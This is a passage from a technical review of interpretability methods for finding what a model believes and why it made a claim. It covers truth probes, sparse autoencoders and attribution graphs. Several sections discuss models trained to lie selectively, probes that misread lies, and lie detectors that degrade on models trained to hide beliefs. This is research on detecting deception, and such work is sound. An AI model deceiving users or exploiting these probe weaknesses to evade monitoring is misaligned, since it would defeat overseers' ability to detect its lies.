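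They also tested highly imbalanced training data, like that in a search for rare malicious commands among safe ones. When at least 99% of the commands were safe, no method trained on them scored above an AUROC of 0.75. Finally, they mixed math solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no agreed truth value. The methods gave scores about as extreme to the political claims as to the math. No method handled all of these problems reliably. For matching claims to beliefs, the result about agreement is especially worrying, because a user who suggests that the museum is closed introduces the kind of feature that misleads these probes.

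### Perfect aliasing

Labels rule out arbitrary features such as "Banana", but not features that agree with the labels on every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026) works out this problem for a model that tells the truth to some people and lies to others.

In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt contains a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1 in every round, so no letter has a fixed meaning. The table shows a round in which K stands for 1 and L for 0.

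| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is supposed to be honest. Each example is labeled with the secret bit, which in these conversations always equals the prescribed answer. Training a probe for the prescribed answer would therefore use the same activations and labels, and would produce the same probe. The training data doesn't determine whether the probe's score indicates that a statement is true or that the model is supposed to say it. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two labels *perfect aliasing*.

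In conversations with rivals, the labels are opposites. Let s₁ be the probe's score for a randomly chosen rival conversation in which the bit is 1, and s₀ its score for one in which the bit is 0. As a truth detector, the probe has an AUROC of

A(truth) = Pr(s₁ > s₀) + ½ Pr(s₁ = s₀).

As a detector of the prescribed answer, it should give the higher score when the bit is 0, because the prescribed answer is then 1. So

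A(prescribed) = Pr(s₀ > s₁) + ½ Pr(s₀ = s₁).

The two AUROCs add up to exactly one because either s₁ is larger, s₀ is larger, or they are equal. This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any model or probe. If a truth probe has an AUROC of 0.1 on lies, it has an AUROC of 0.9 as a detector of the prescribed answer. A very low AUROC is therefore poor evidence that the model has hidden or lost the truth, though people might read it that way.

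Jayabahu used rewards to train a Gemma-2-9B model on the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally conversations averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations over three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival conversations, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same rival conversations. So the activations still contained the secret bit, but the probe trained on ally conversations ranked the lies almost perfectly backward.

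The comparison isn't quite fair, because the mixed probe was trained on about 700 examples and the ally probe on about 350. The mixed probe's training data also included labeled lies, which wouldn't be available to someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying. Jayabahu didn't test the two probes with equal amounts of data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The mixed probe's scores on allies are also missing from the records, so it may not have worked equally well for both kinds of user.

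A more important limitation is that the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have read a copy of the input carried through the network rather than the model's own conclusion. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A mixed probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but in this version it stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only later, which suggests it was reading the result of a computation. However, the models in this version lied to rivals much less consistently, and three attempts failed to train one to lie reliably about a bit it had to work out. The combination of constant lying and a nearly reversed probe was therefore seen only with stated bits.

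Aliasing also doesn't force a probe to follow the prescribed answer. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the probe trained on allies still tracked the truth fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The usual check, testing the probe on additional honest examples, can't show whether it will follow the truth or the prescribed answer. For one version of the prompt, two of Jayabahu's probes for the same Llama-3.1-8B model were perfect on new conversations with allies, but on the same rival conversations, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

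The museum assistant has the same problem in ordinary use, because in most of its conversations the true answer is also the answer it is supposed to give. If a leading question then makes agreement the expected answer, a probe trained on those conversations might give "The museum is closed" a high score because it is the expected answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that when a probe was trained on a model's first answers and then left unchanged, its scores followed whichever answer the model kept after the user spoke again. The same problem makes this result hard to interpret, since either the model's belief changed or the probe was tracking the model's answers all along.

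### Tests under role-play

Role-play creates a similar conflict by design. When a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, a high probe score might mean that the model now treats the statement as true. It might instead reflect what the character believes, or how likely those words are in that setting.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried to separate these possibilities. They define a model's *default belief* as what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. To check for it, they asked each question five times and discarded questions the assistant got wrong. They then had three models play 15 characters, including a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*, and answer about 100 questions as each one. With the matching answers from the ordinary assistant, this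 gave 8,916 responses. A probe succeeds if it scores the assistant's answers as truer than the character's.

A probe could pass this test just by noticing the prompt, because all the false answers came after an instruction to play a character. So von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the same character's prompt. They added three tests in which the true answer conflicts with something a probe might have learned instead:

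- For likelihood, the prompt contains questions answered wrongly because a scoring rule rewards false answers, which makes another false answer more likely than a true one.
- For the character's belief, the prompt describes someone who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to express it.
- For compliance, the true answer breaks a formatting rule and the false one follows it. If the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

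The table shows AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the nine probes, each described by its training data. The "Did you lie?" probe comes from Cooney and colleagues, and the last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same character's prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
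| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All five probes seem to track the default belief when the two answers have separate prompts, but two of them fall below chance when both answers have the same prompt. The worst problem is compliance, which the four older probes in the table strongly confuse with truth. Compliance is close to Jayabahu's prescribed answer. Models learn to be honest in training, so in most training data for probes, true statements also comply with what the model is supposed to do. Likelihood misleads one of the five probes, and none of them follows the character's belief over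 the truth.

The new probe learned from true and false statements, their negations, and questions where the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. These questions separate truth from both compliance and likelihood, so the probe's perfect scores on those two tests aren't surprising. Its scores of 0.980 and 0.976 on the characters are better evidence, because its training data included no characters, and it scored at least 0.900 in all three models. There are probably other confounders. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt.

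It's debatable whether a probe is always wrong to follow the character. Von Klinski and colleagues define lying relative to the default assistant partly for safety, since a false answer can harm a user whatever the model's reason for giving it. But Cooney and colleagues point out that some role-playing prompts may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief. If we attribute beliefs to a model only in the context where it makes the claim, a probe whose output still matches the default belief would be wrong in such a case. Its output would match what the ordinary assistant would say about the museum, but not necessarily what the model treats as true while playing someone else.

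In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for such changes in belief. They had models play historical figures and used supervised truth probes to score statements that the figure would have believed but that are false today, such as, for Darwin, that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. They scaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

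Prompts changed what the models said but had little effect on these scores. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the style of a character raised the scores by only 0.05, and the model defended the character's false beliefs 14% of the time when challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree". More thorough character training raised the scores by 0.124, and the model then defended the beliefs 62% of the time. The largest change came from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. It raised the scores of statements denying or endorsing historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time.

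So playing a character usually leaves the model's representation of truth much as it was, while some kinds of training change it. The probe scores roughly match the model's behavior, which supports this conclusion. The model defended about 7% of statements with a low score (one standard deviation below average) and 27% of those with a high one. But Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and one of their results suggests this. After the model was trained on the 300 answers, statements the character would have believed had an average score of 0.43. The training had added only 0.05, so these statements must already have scored well above ordinary falsehoods, possibly because the probe was responding to how plausible or familiar they sounded.

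Detection is also harder when training has made a model lie. Cooney and colleagues tested two probes on the models they had trained to hide beliefs. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so chance is 0.5. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 on prompted lies to 0.65 on these models. The other probe, trained on honest and dishonest instructions, fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Some labels may be wrong, because the evidence that the models held these beliefs came largely from their written reasoning. Even so, Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

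### Which question a truth probe can answer

A truth probe tests a proposition that someone has already chosen. At best, it shows whether the model represents that proposition as true. For that, its training data must include cases where the true answer is not the expected, likely or compliant one. Results from the new probe by von Klinski and colleagues suggest that this is possible for simple facts, though only in models of up to 70 billion parameters and in single-turn conversations.

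The model processes a contrast pair as new input, in separate runs from the one in which it made the claim. A high score for "Is the museum closed today? Yes" may therefore show only that the model can work out the answer when asked, not that it had done so when it made the claim. A supervised probe can avoid this problem by using activations from the original run, at the tokens of the claim, though those activations also reflect the words already written.

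Neither kind of probe generates candidates for the basis of a claim. To find out why the model said the museum was closed, a researcher would have to write down "The museum shuts on Mondays", "Today is Monday", "A pipe has burst" and "The user thinks the museum is closed", and test each one. The probe might well give all four a high score, even if the model had used only one, and it would not score a fifth proposition that nobody had written down.

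A good score doesn't show that the model used the state, either. Jayabahu pushed the lying Gemma model's activations along the direction from which the mixed probe had read the secret bit perfectly, and at most 2 in 1,000 of the model's answers to rivals became truthful. A stronger push in Qwen2.5-14B raised the share to 57%, but the push might only have favored the answer "1", which was the true one in all the cases counted. In a version of Gemma instructed to lie, the ally probe's direction affected the answers more than the mixed probe's did, although the ally probe was much worse at detecting the truth.

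## Concept dictionaries built in advance

A probe can test only propositions that someone has thought to write down. A concept dictionary might remove that limit, because researchers train it in advance on a large amount of unlabeled text, and its entries can then suggest candidates to test. However, the entries stand for concepts rather than propositions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Reading concepts from individual neurons rarely works, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions in activation space instead. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe its two parts. The *encoder* turns an activation x into a code,

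f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

and the *decoder* turns the code back into an approximate activation,

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

Each dictionary entry, or feature, is a column of W_dec, and the code has one number for each feature. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero, so the reconstruction x̂ is a fixed vector plus a few features, each multiplied by its number in the code. One of their dictionaries for GPT-2 small describes activations of 768 numbers using 24,576 features, about 43 of which are active at a typical token.

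Training adjusts both parts to minimize

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x)).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes codes that use many features, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. In a common variant, TopK, the encoder instead keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The loss doesn't measure whether features are meaningful or track truth. Researchers still expect meaningful features because any one piece of text involves few of the concepts that occur across all text. A code that uses few features should therefore be easiest to find if each feature matches something that recurs, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers.

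Trained features don't come with labels. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to add them. A language model reads some texts that strongly activate a feature and some that don't, then writes a label describing what the first group has in common. The label's score measures how well a language model can use it to predict which other texts activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored the labels of dictionaries with about 32,000 entries, using equal numbers of active and inactive texts. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

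Labels can also be plainly wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that picked out Italian items with an AUROC of 0.989 but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### Looking up the museum claim

Suppose a researcher has a dictionary for one layer of the museum assistant and wants to know why it said that the museum is closed today. The procedure has five steps:

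1. Run the model on the original conversation and save the activations at that layer. These should include the tokens of the claim and the earlier tokens where the answer may already have settled.
2. Put each activation through the encoder and list the active features.
3. Read their labels and set aside features for grammar, punctuation and the like.
4. Choose the features that might have led to the claim.
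5. Intervene on each one. If d is the feature's direction and f its number in the code, subtract f·d from the activation, let the model continue, and see whether the claim becomes less likely. Removing other features of similar strength provides a control.

The list from step 2 might include features for museums, closure, Mondays and web pages. The same features could be active if the model had read that a different museum closes on Mondays, so in step 4 the researcher has to guess which proposition connects the concepts and whether the model believes it. If removing the Monday feature in step 5 makes the claim less likely, something about Mondays mattered, but it might have been the rule, the date, or both.

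One remedy is to build relations into the dictionary. *AlignSAE* (2025) describes a dictionary for GPT-2 that has 10,000 or 100,000 ordinary features plus one reserved slot for each relation on a list. Training uses labeled examples to make the correct slot the strongest. As with propositional probes, someone has to write the list beforehand. An active slot identifies only the relation, so the researcher still has to work out what it relates.

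### Known and unknown entities

A feature can come closer to a proposition when the token on which it is active supplies the subject. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) reports features of this kind, and its experiments are the best evidence that dictionary features can influence what a model claims.

They asked Gemma 2 models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature they then calculated a separation score at the last token of the entity's name,

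s = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active),

and the reverse for features of unknown entities. They kept the features whose *lowest* score across the four kinds of entity was highest, so a feature that worked only for films could not win. In Gemma 2 2B, the best known-entity feature was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the best unknown-entity feature on the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine".

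Ferrando and colleagues next asked the chat version of the model about unknown entities. When they added the unknown-entity direction to its activations, it refused to answer almost 100% of the time. The same change made it decline to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals on average. For example, the model had declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but it invented one after this change.

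Steering alone is weak evidence here, because the added vector was about twice as long as the activation it was added to. But Ferrando and colleagues also changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply, so the model's ordinary refusals did depend on that direction. They also found part of the mechanism. Adding the direction made later attention heads, including those that normally retrieve facts about the entity, attend less to its name. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

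The unknown-entity feature roughly means that the model can't recall facts about the entity just named. If it were active at the museum's name, the claim would be less likely to be based on remembered opening hours. But the known-entity feature would not show *which* fact the model had recalled, or whether that fact was correct. To predict whether an answer would be correct, Ferrando and colleagues looked for a different feature, active just before the answer. The best one, in an earlier Gemma model, is also active on phrases such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". It separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.732, which is too low to determine whether any single claim is correct.

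Other features are related to whether the model relies on its memory or the web page. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) studies questions for which the supplied text contradicts what the model learned in training. According to the summary in *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), some features correlate with which source the model follows, and changing them can push it toward the text or toward its memory. This would help to tell whether the museum claim came from memory or the web page, though it would identify only the type of source. A dictionary may not be necessary for this. According to the same summary, Minder and colleagues fine-tuned models on this choice and found a single direction that controls it.

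### The Hypocrisy Gap

Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, used dictionaries to look for cases where a model agrees with a user although it represents the user as wrong. They first gave three models of up to 8 billion parameters a question with a proposed answer and asked, neutrally, whether the answer was correct. They trained a truth probe on the dictionary codes from these prompts. Then a user asserted a wrong answer, and the model had to explain its view in a few sentences and state whether the user was correct. The gap is

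H(x) = T(x) − F(x),

where T(x) is the probe's score for the correct answer under neutral questioning and F(x) is the score of the model's average code over the text it wrote under pressure. Both scores are standardized. A large gap is supposed to mean that the model recognizes the truth when asked neutrally but writes something else for the user.

The gap detected agreement with the user better than a baseline that compared the probabilities of the two verdicts before the model wrote its explanation. But the separate published results for T and F suggest a different reason for this. F should be low when the model agrees with the user, so a fair comparison reverses F's ranking, which changes its AUROC from 0.237 to 1 − 0.237 = 0.763.

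| Model | Verdict probabilities | Gap (H) | Neutral score (T) | Explanation score (F), reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.421 | 0.731 | 0.575 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.453 | 0.549 | 0.534 | 0.532 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.499 | 0.587 | 0.494 | 0.639 |

In two of the three models, comparing the explanation score with the supposed belief made detection worse than using the explanation score alone. There is therefore little evidence that the method detects a mismatch between what the model believes and what it says. It may mostly detect that the text sides with the user, especially since the averaged text includes the verdict. T also comes from a neutral run, so it doesn't measure what the model believed after the user had spoken.

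Shiromani and colleagues raised the AUROC to 0.964 and 0.943 in two other models by fine-tuning existing dictionaries on data from the same benchmark. They describe the fine-tuned dictionaries as specialized diagnostic tools and did not try to keep the features readable, although readable features were the main reason to use a dictionary for finding the basis of a claim.

### Comparisons with ordinary probes

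Shiromani and colleagues didn't compare their probe with one trained on the raw activations, so we can't tell from their results whether the dictionary helped. Kantamneni and colleagues made this comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They trained five standard types of classifier on activations from Gemma 2 9B. The dictionary probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

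It would be easy to make dictionaries look good by trying many and reporting the best. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined someone who picks a method for each task using validation data, and asked whether adding dictionary probes to the choices improved the results on separate test data. With plenty of clean data it made them slightly worse. They had expected the dictionary to help more under difficult conditions, since its features might steer a probe toward real concepts and away from noise. They tried four such conditions:

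- With scarce data, from 2 to 1,024 training examples, the dictionary probes gave no average improvement.
- With unbalanced classes, where one class made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the examples, there was again none.
- With up to half of the training labels flipped at random, a dictionary probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression.
- When the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, the dictionary probes often did worse than logistic regression.

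Dictionary probes on the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of the datasets. An earlier study had found a small advantage for dictionaries by combining features from all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, dictionary probes beat the baselines on 19.6% of the datasets, but this fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use all the tokens.

One feature for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French. The feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Its label didn't indicate this, so a researcher who relied on the label would have concluded that the model wasn't representing living rooms when it processed the French sentences.

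Peng and colleagues point out that a dictionary starts at a disadvantage in such tests, because its code is computed from the activation and so can't contain information the activation lacks. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found that using raw activations doesn't guarantee reliable results either. They looked for dictionary features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. On the dataset used for the search, the best single features were right about 80% of the time and ordinary probes about 90%. Both were erratic on four other datasets, with the features doing badly on yes-or-no questions about a passage and the probe on questions about celebrities.

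The dictionary contained better features for some of these datasets, but the search on the first dataset had missed them. Ferrando and colleagues searched across four kinds of entity at once, which may be why their features carried over from one kind to another. Nobody has a comparable set of test cases for a claim about a museum, so a researcher might easily select a feature that fits the available examples but not the claim.

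### New combinations of concepts

Claims often combine familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways, such as a burst pipe closing a museum. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether dictionaries can handle such combinations, using simulated activations whose true concepts are known. Each example has only a few active concepts, compressed into fewer dimensions than there are concepts in total. In the simplest version, the training data pairs concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. A classifier can then do well in training by treating concept 2 as a sign of concept 1, a mistake that shows up when it is tested on concepts 1 and 3 together.

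Given the true dictionary, a slower method that searches for the best sparse code separately for each activation led to about 97% accuracy on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts, so the activations did contain the information. The autoencoders' codes offered no consistent advantage over the raw activations, and more training data didn't fix this. Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its single-step encoder with the slower search, but the results hardly improved because the features themselves pointed in the wrong directions.

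These failures come from simulations. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary learned with the slower method gave an average accuracy of 95.8%, compared with 94.6% for an autoencoder and 95.6% for an ordinary probe. Those tests used familiar combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural text. It is therefore still unknown whether dictionaries for language models fail in the same way.

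The same paper gives a reason not to rely on linear probes alone. If a model uses a million concepts, 100 at a time, the paper estimates that a nonlinear method could recover them all from about 920 dimensions, while a linear one would need about 20,000. A typical residual stream has about 4,000 dimensions, which would be enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear one.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

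Two dictionaries trained on the same model can differ in most of their features. If the model had one true list of features, any two good dictionaries for it should agree. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other and counted it as shared if the two pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Only 30% of features were shared in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, and 42% in the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 32,000. Even among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

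Some of the unshared features are meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The closest feature in the other dictionary was unrelated. So each training run misses some concepts that another would have found.

A dictionary's size also affects which features it contains. Leask and colleagues copied features from larger dictionaries for GPT-2 into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the feature had added something new, and if it got worse, the dictionary was now representing the same thing twice. Some features were new, such as one for "make sure" in a dictionary with 1,536 entries, which had no similar feature in a dictionary with 768. Others were narrower versions of features in the smaller dictionary, a pattern researchers call *feature splitting*.

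Larger dictionaries also merge concepts. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe a blue square with two of its six features. A larger one may have nine features, one for each combination, because the sparsity penalty is lower for a single "blue square" feature than for separate "blue" and "square" features. To test for merging, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. The second autoencoder split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

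A feature that merges several concepts, such as "museum closed on Monday", looks much like a proposition but shows only that the concepts occur together. It could also be active on "The museum used to be closed on Mondays". A large enough dictionary might learn such a feature, but only if the combination appeared often enough in the training data.

A specific feature can also displace a general one, which researchers call *absorption*. Paulo and Belrose mention the example of a feature for words starting with L that may stay inactive on "lion" because a separate feature for that word is active. In the museum case, a feature for closed museums might keep the general closure feature inactive. A feature's absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that the model wasn't representing the concept.

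The result of a lookup therefore depends on the dictionary. With one dictionary, a researcher would remove "closed museum", and with another, "museum" and "closed" separately, which may have different effects. It may be safer to remove a group of related features than a single one. Gerasimov and colleagues, whose work Delisle and Tan discuss in the paper described next, found that sets of features largely span the same space in different runs even when the individual features don't recur.

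### Massive activations

Before intervening, a researcher has to decide which features are important, and a common method is to rank them by how much removing them worsens the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that the top-ranked features can be accidents of training. Many models produce a few extremely large values, called *massive activations*, which can be mostly independent of the input and which draw attention to particular tokens. In the middle layers Delisle and Tan studied, these values caused 70% to 99.9% of the variation in activations to lie along a single direction.

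A dictionary can reproduce this large component in many ways. Suppose the component is (10, 0). A feature (1, 0) with strength 10 reproduces it exactly, but so do two features (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with strength 6.25, because their second coordinates cancel. If a researcher removes the first of the two, (5, −3.75) is left. The −3.75 was not in the original activation and may badly disrupt the model. The removed feature then appears important, although another training run would have used a different pair.

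In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second dictionary trained with a different random seed. In the affected models, about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features would typically have no match. The same distortion makes dictionaries look more complete than they are. One for Qwen 2.5 7B accounted for 99.96% of the variation in activations, but almost all of that variation lay along the dominant direction. The dictionary missed 33% of the variation in other directions, which carries most of the content.

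Delisle and Tan remove the dominant component before training the dictionary and add it back afterward. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing dictionary, leaving out of the ranking any features that point partly along the dominant direction works nearly as well. This also made interventions more effective. They changed up to five top-ranked features to try to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject changed but not when another noun did. In Pythia 1.4B, the success rate rose from 0% to 31.9%. In GPT-2 and Qwen it stayed below 10%, so a better ranking doesn't guarantee features that control what a model writes.

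The two Gemma 2 models they tested were largely unaffected, which is one reason the entity features are probably safe from this problem. The other is that Ferrando and colleagues selected the features based on when they were active rather than on the damage caused by removing them.

### Discovery and detection

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing the comparisons with simpler methods. Peng and colleagues think the negative results apply only to tasks in which the researcher names a concept first and then tries to detect it or make the model write about it. Simpler methods are good at those tasks. A dictionary is more useful when the researcher doesn't know in advance which concept is relevant, even if the concept itself is familiar. An example is finding which concepts predict whether people will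 click on a headline.

Kantamneni and colleagues made a discovery of this sort in their own data. One of their tasks was to distinguish texts by people from texts by ChatGPT. A single feature did this with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was mainly active on periods and other punctuation. This led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space, so a probe could succeed without learning anything about style. They later reached the same conclusion with an ordinary probe, by checking which tokens in a large collection of text it scored highest, so such discoveries don't strictly require a dictionary. But a dictionary divides the differences between the two classes into features that a researcher can examine separately, while an ordinary probe combines them into one direction.

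The distinction fits the two questions about a claim fairly well. To find out whether the model believes that the museum is closed, a researcher already has the proposition, and a probe on the raw activations usually works better. Finding the basis for the claim is closer to discovery. A researcher who had thought only of opening hours might find an active feature for agreeing with people, write down the proposition that the user thinks the museum is closed, and rerun the conversation with a neutral question. This works only if the dictionary has an entry for the concept and the entry is active. If the entry is missing, the main warning would be a large reconstruction error, which massive activations can hide.

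## Attribution computed for a single output

A dictionary lists the features that were active when a model made a claim, but it doesn't show which of them led to the claim. An *attribution graph* estimates this for all the active features at once. Researchers choose one token of the output, such as "closed", and compute how much each feature contributed to later features and to the model's score for that token. If the estimates are right, the links in the graph provide much of the information that the support links provide in Chalmers's reason log.

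### How researchers make a graph

A link between two features is easy to compute if it is linear, meaning that doubling the first feature doubles its contribution to the second. In a transformer, a major obstacle is the *feed-forward layer*, which processes each token separately. It contains thousands of artificial neurons, each of which adds up its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the total. A sparse autoencoder's feature typically involves many neurons, so tracing its effect through the layer means accounting for all of their nonlinear functions.

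Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explored a way around this with *transcoders*. A transcoder predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activation it receives. The transcoder uses a wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. These units, the features, can replace the feed-forward layer's neurons.

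Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature reads from the residual stream x at one layer, and its activity is

a = JumpReLU(w · x),

where w is a list of learned weights and JumpReLU keeps a number above a threshold but turns anything lower into zero. The feature can then contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Training minimizes the difference between the predicted and actual outputs, plus a penalty for using many features. Ameisen and colleagues work at Anthropic, and their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features.

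They make a graph in seven steps:

1. Replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoder.
2. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to the difference between the layer's actual output and the transcoder's prediction.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the factors that rescale (or normalize) the residual stream. Both keep their values from the original run.
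4. Compute the link from each feature s to each later feature t as A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t), where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s → t) is its linear effect on the input to t.
5. Prune the nodes and links that had little influence on the chosen token.
6. Group features that play similar roles, such as several features for the word "digital".
7. Change groups of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

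The second step matters because the transcoder is not accurate enough alone. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on prompts that an 18-layer research model completed correctly but without great confidence. When the best transcoder replaced the feed-forward layers, the most likely next token stayed the same only 50% of the time. Steps 2 and 3 make the replacement's output match the original's exactly on the prompt being studied. Because the method guarantees this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

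### An example with three features

Suppose the museum assistant is about to write "closed", and three features are active, one for Monday, one for opening hours and one for closure. The first three links in the table add up to an input of 6 to the closure feature. This is above the feature's threshold of 2, so its activity is 6.

| Link | Activity × linear effect | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Monday → closure | 4 × 0.5 | 2 |
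| Opening hours → closure | 3 × 1 | 3 |
| Error term → closure | – | 1 |
| Closure → output "closed" | 6 × 0.5 | 3 |
| Monday → output "closed" | 4 × 0.25 | 1 |

Together, the last two links raise the model's score for "closed" by 4. The Monday feature contributes both directly and through the closure feature. To measure its total influence, we turn each contribution into a share of what the receiving node gets. The output gets 1/4 of its input directly from Monday and 3/4 from closure, which in turn gets 2/6 of its input from Monday. Monday's influence on the output is therefore

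1/4 + 3/4 × 2/6 = 1/2.

The same calculation gives 3/8 for opening hours and 1/8 for the error term, and the three add up to one. In a real graph, with far more paths, Ameisen and colleagues put all the shares in a matrix A and compute

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where A covers paths of one step, A² paths of two steps, and so on. They ignore the signs of the links, so a feature that pushed against the chosen token can also count as influential. Their default pruning leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the amount of behavior the graph explains by about 20%.

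We can also use the numbers to predict what an intervention will do. If we set the Monday feature to zero, the closure feature's activity falls from 6 to 4, and the score for "closed" rises by only 2 instead of 4. If we set opening hours to zero as well, only the error term's 1 is left, which is below the threshold. The closure feature then switches off and the score doesn't rise, whereas subtracting the two influences from the total would have predicted a rise of 0.5. The shares describe how the score came about in this run, and they can mispredict the effect of a large change.

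Each graph explains one token, but a claim usually has several. For "The museum is closed today", the graph for "closed" is probably enough, because the other words would be mostly the same if the museum were open. When the content is spread over a whole sentence, researchers can combine the graphs for several tokens. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes building one compact graph per sentence by tracing selected tokens in a model's written reasoning.

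### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The simplest published example of matching an answer to an intermediate fact is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". The model might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, as a person would, or it might have memorized that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

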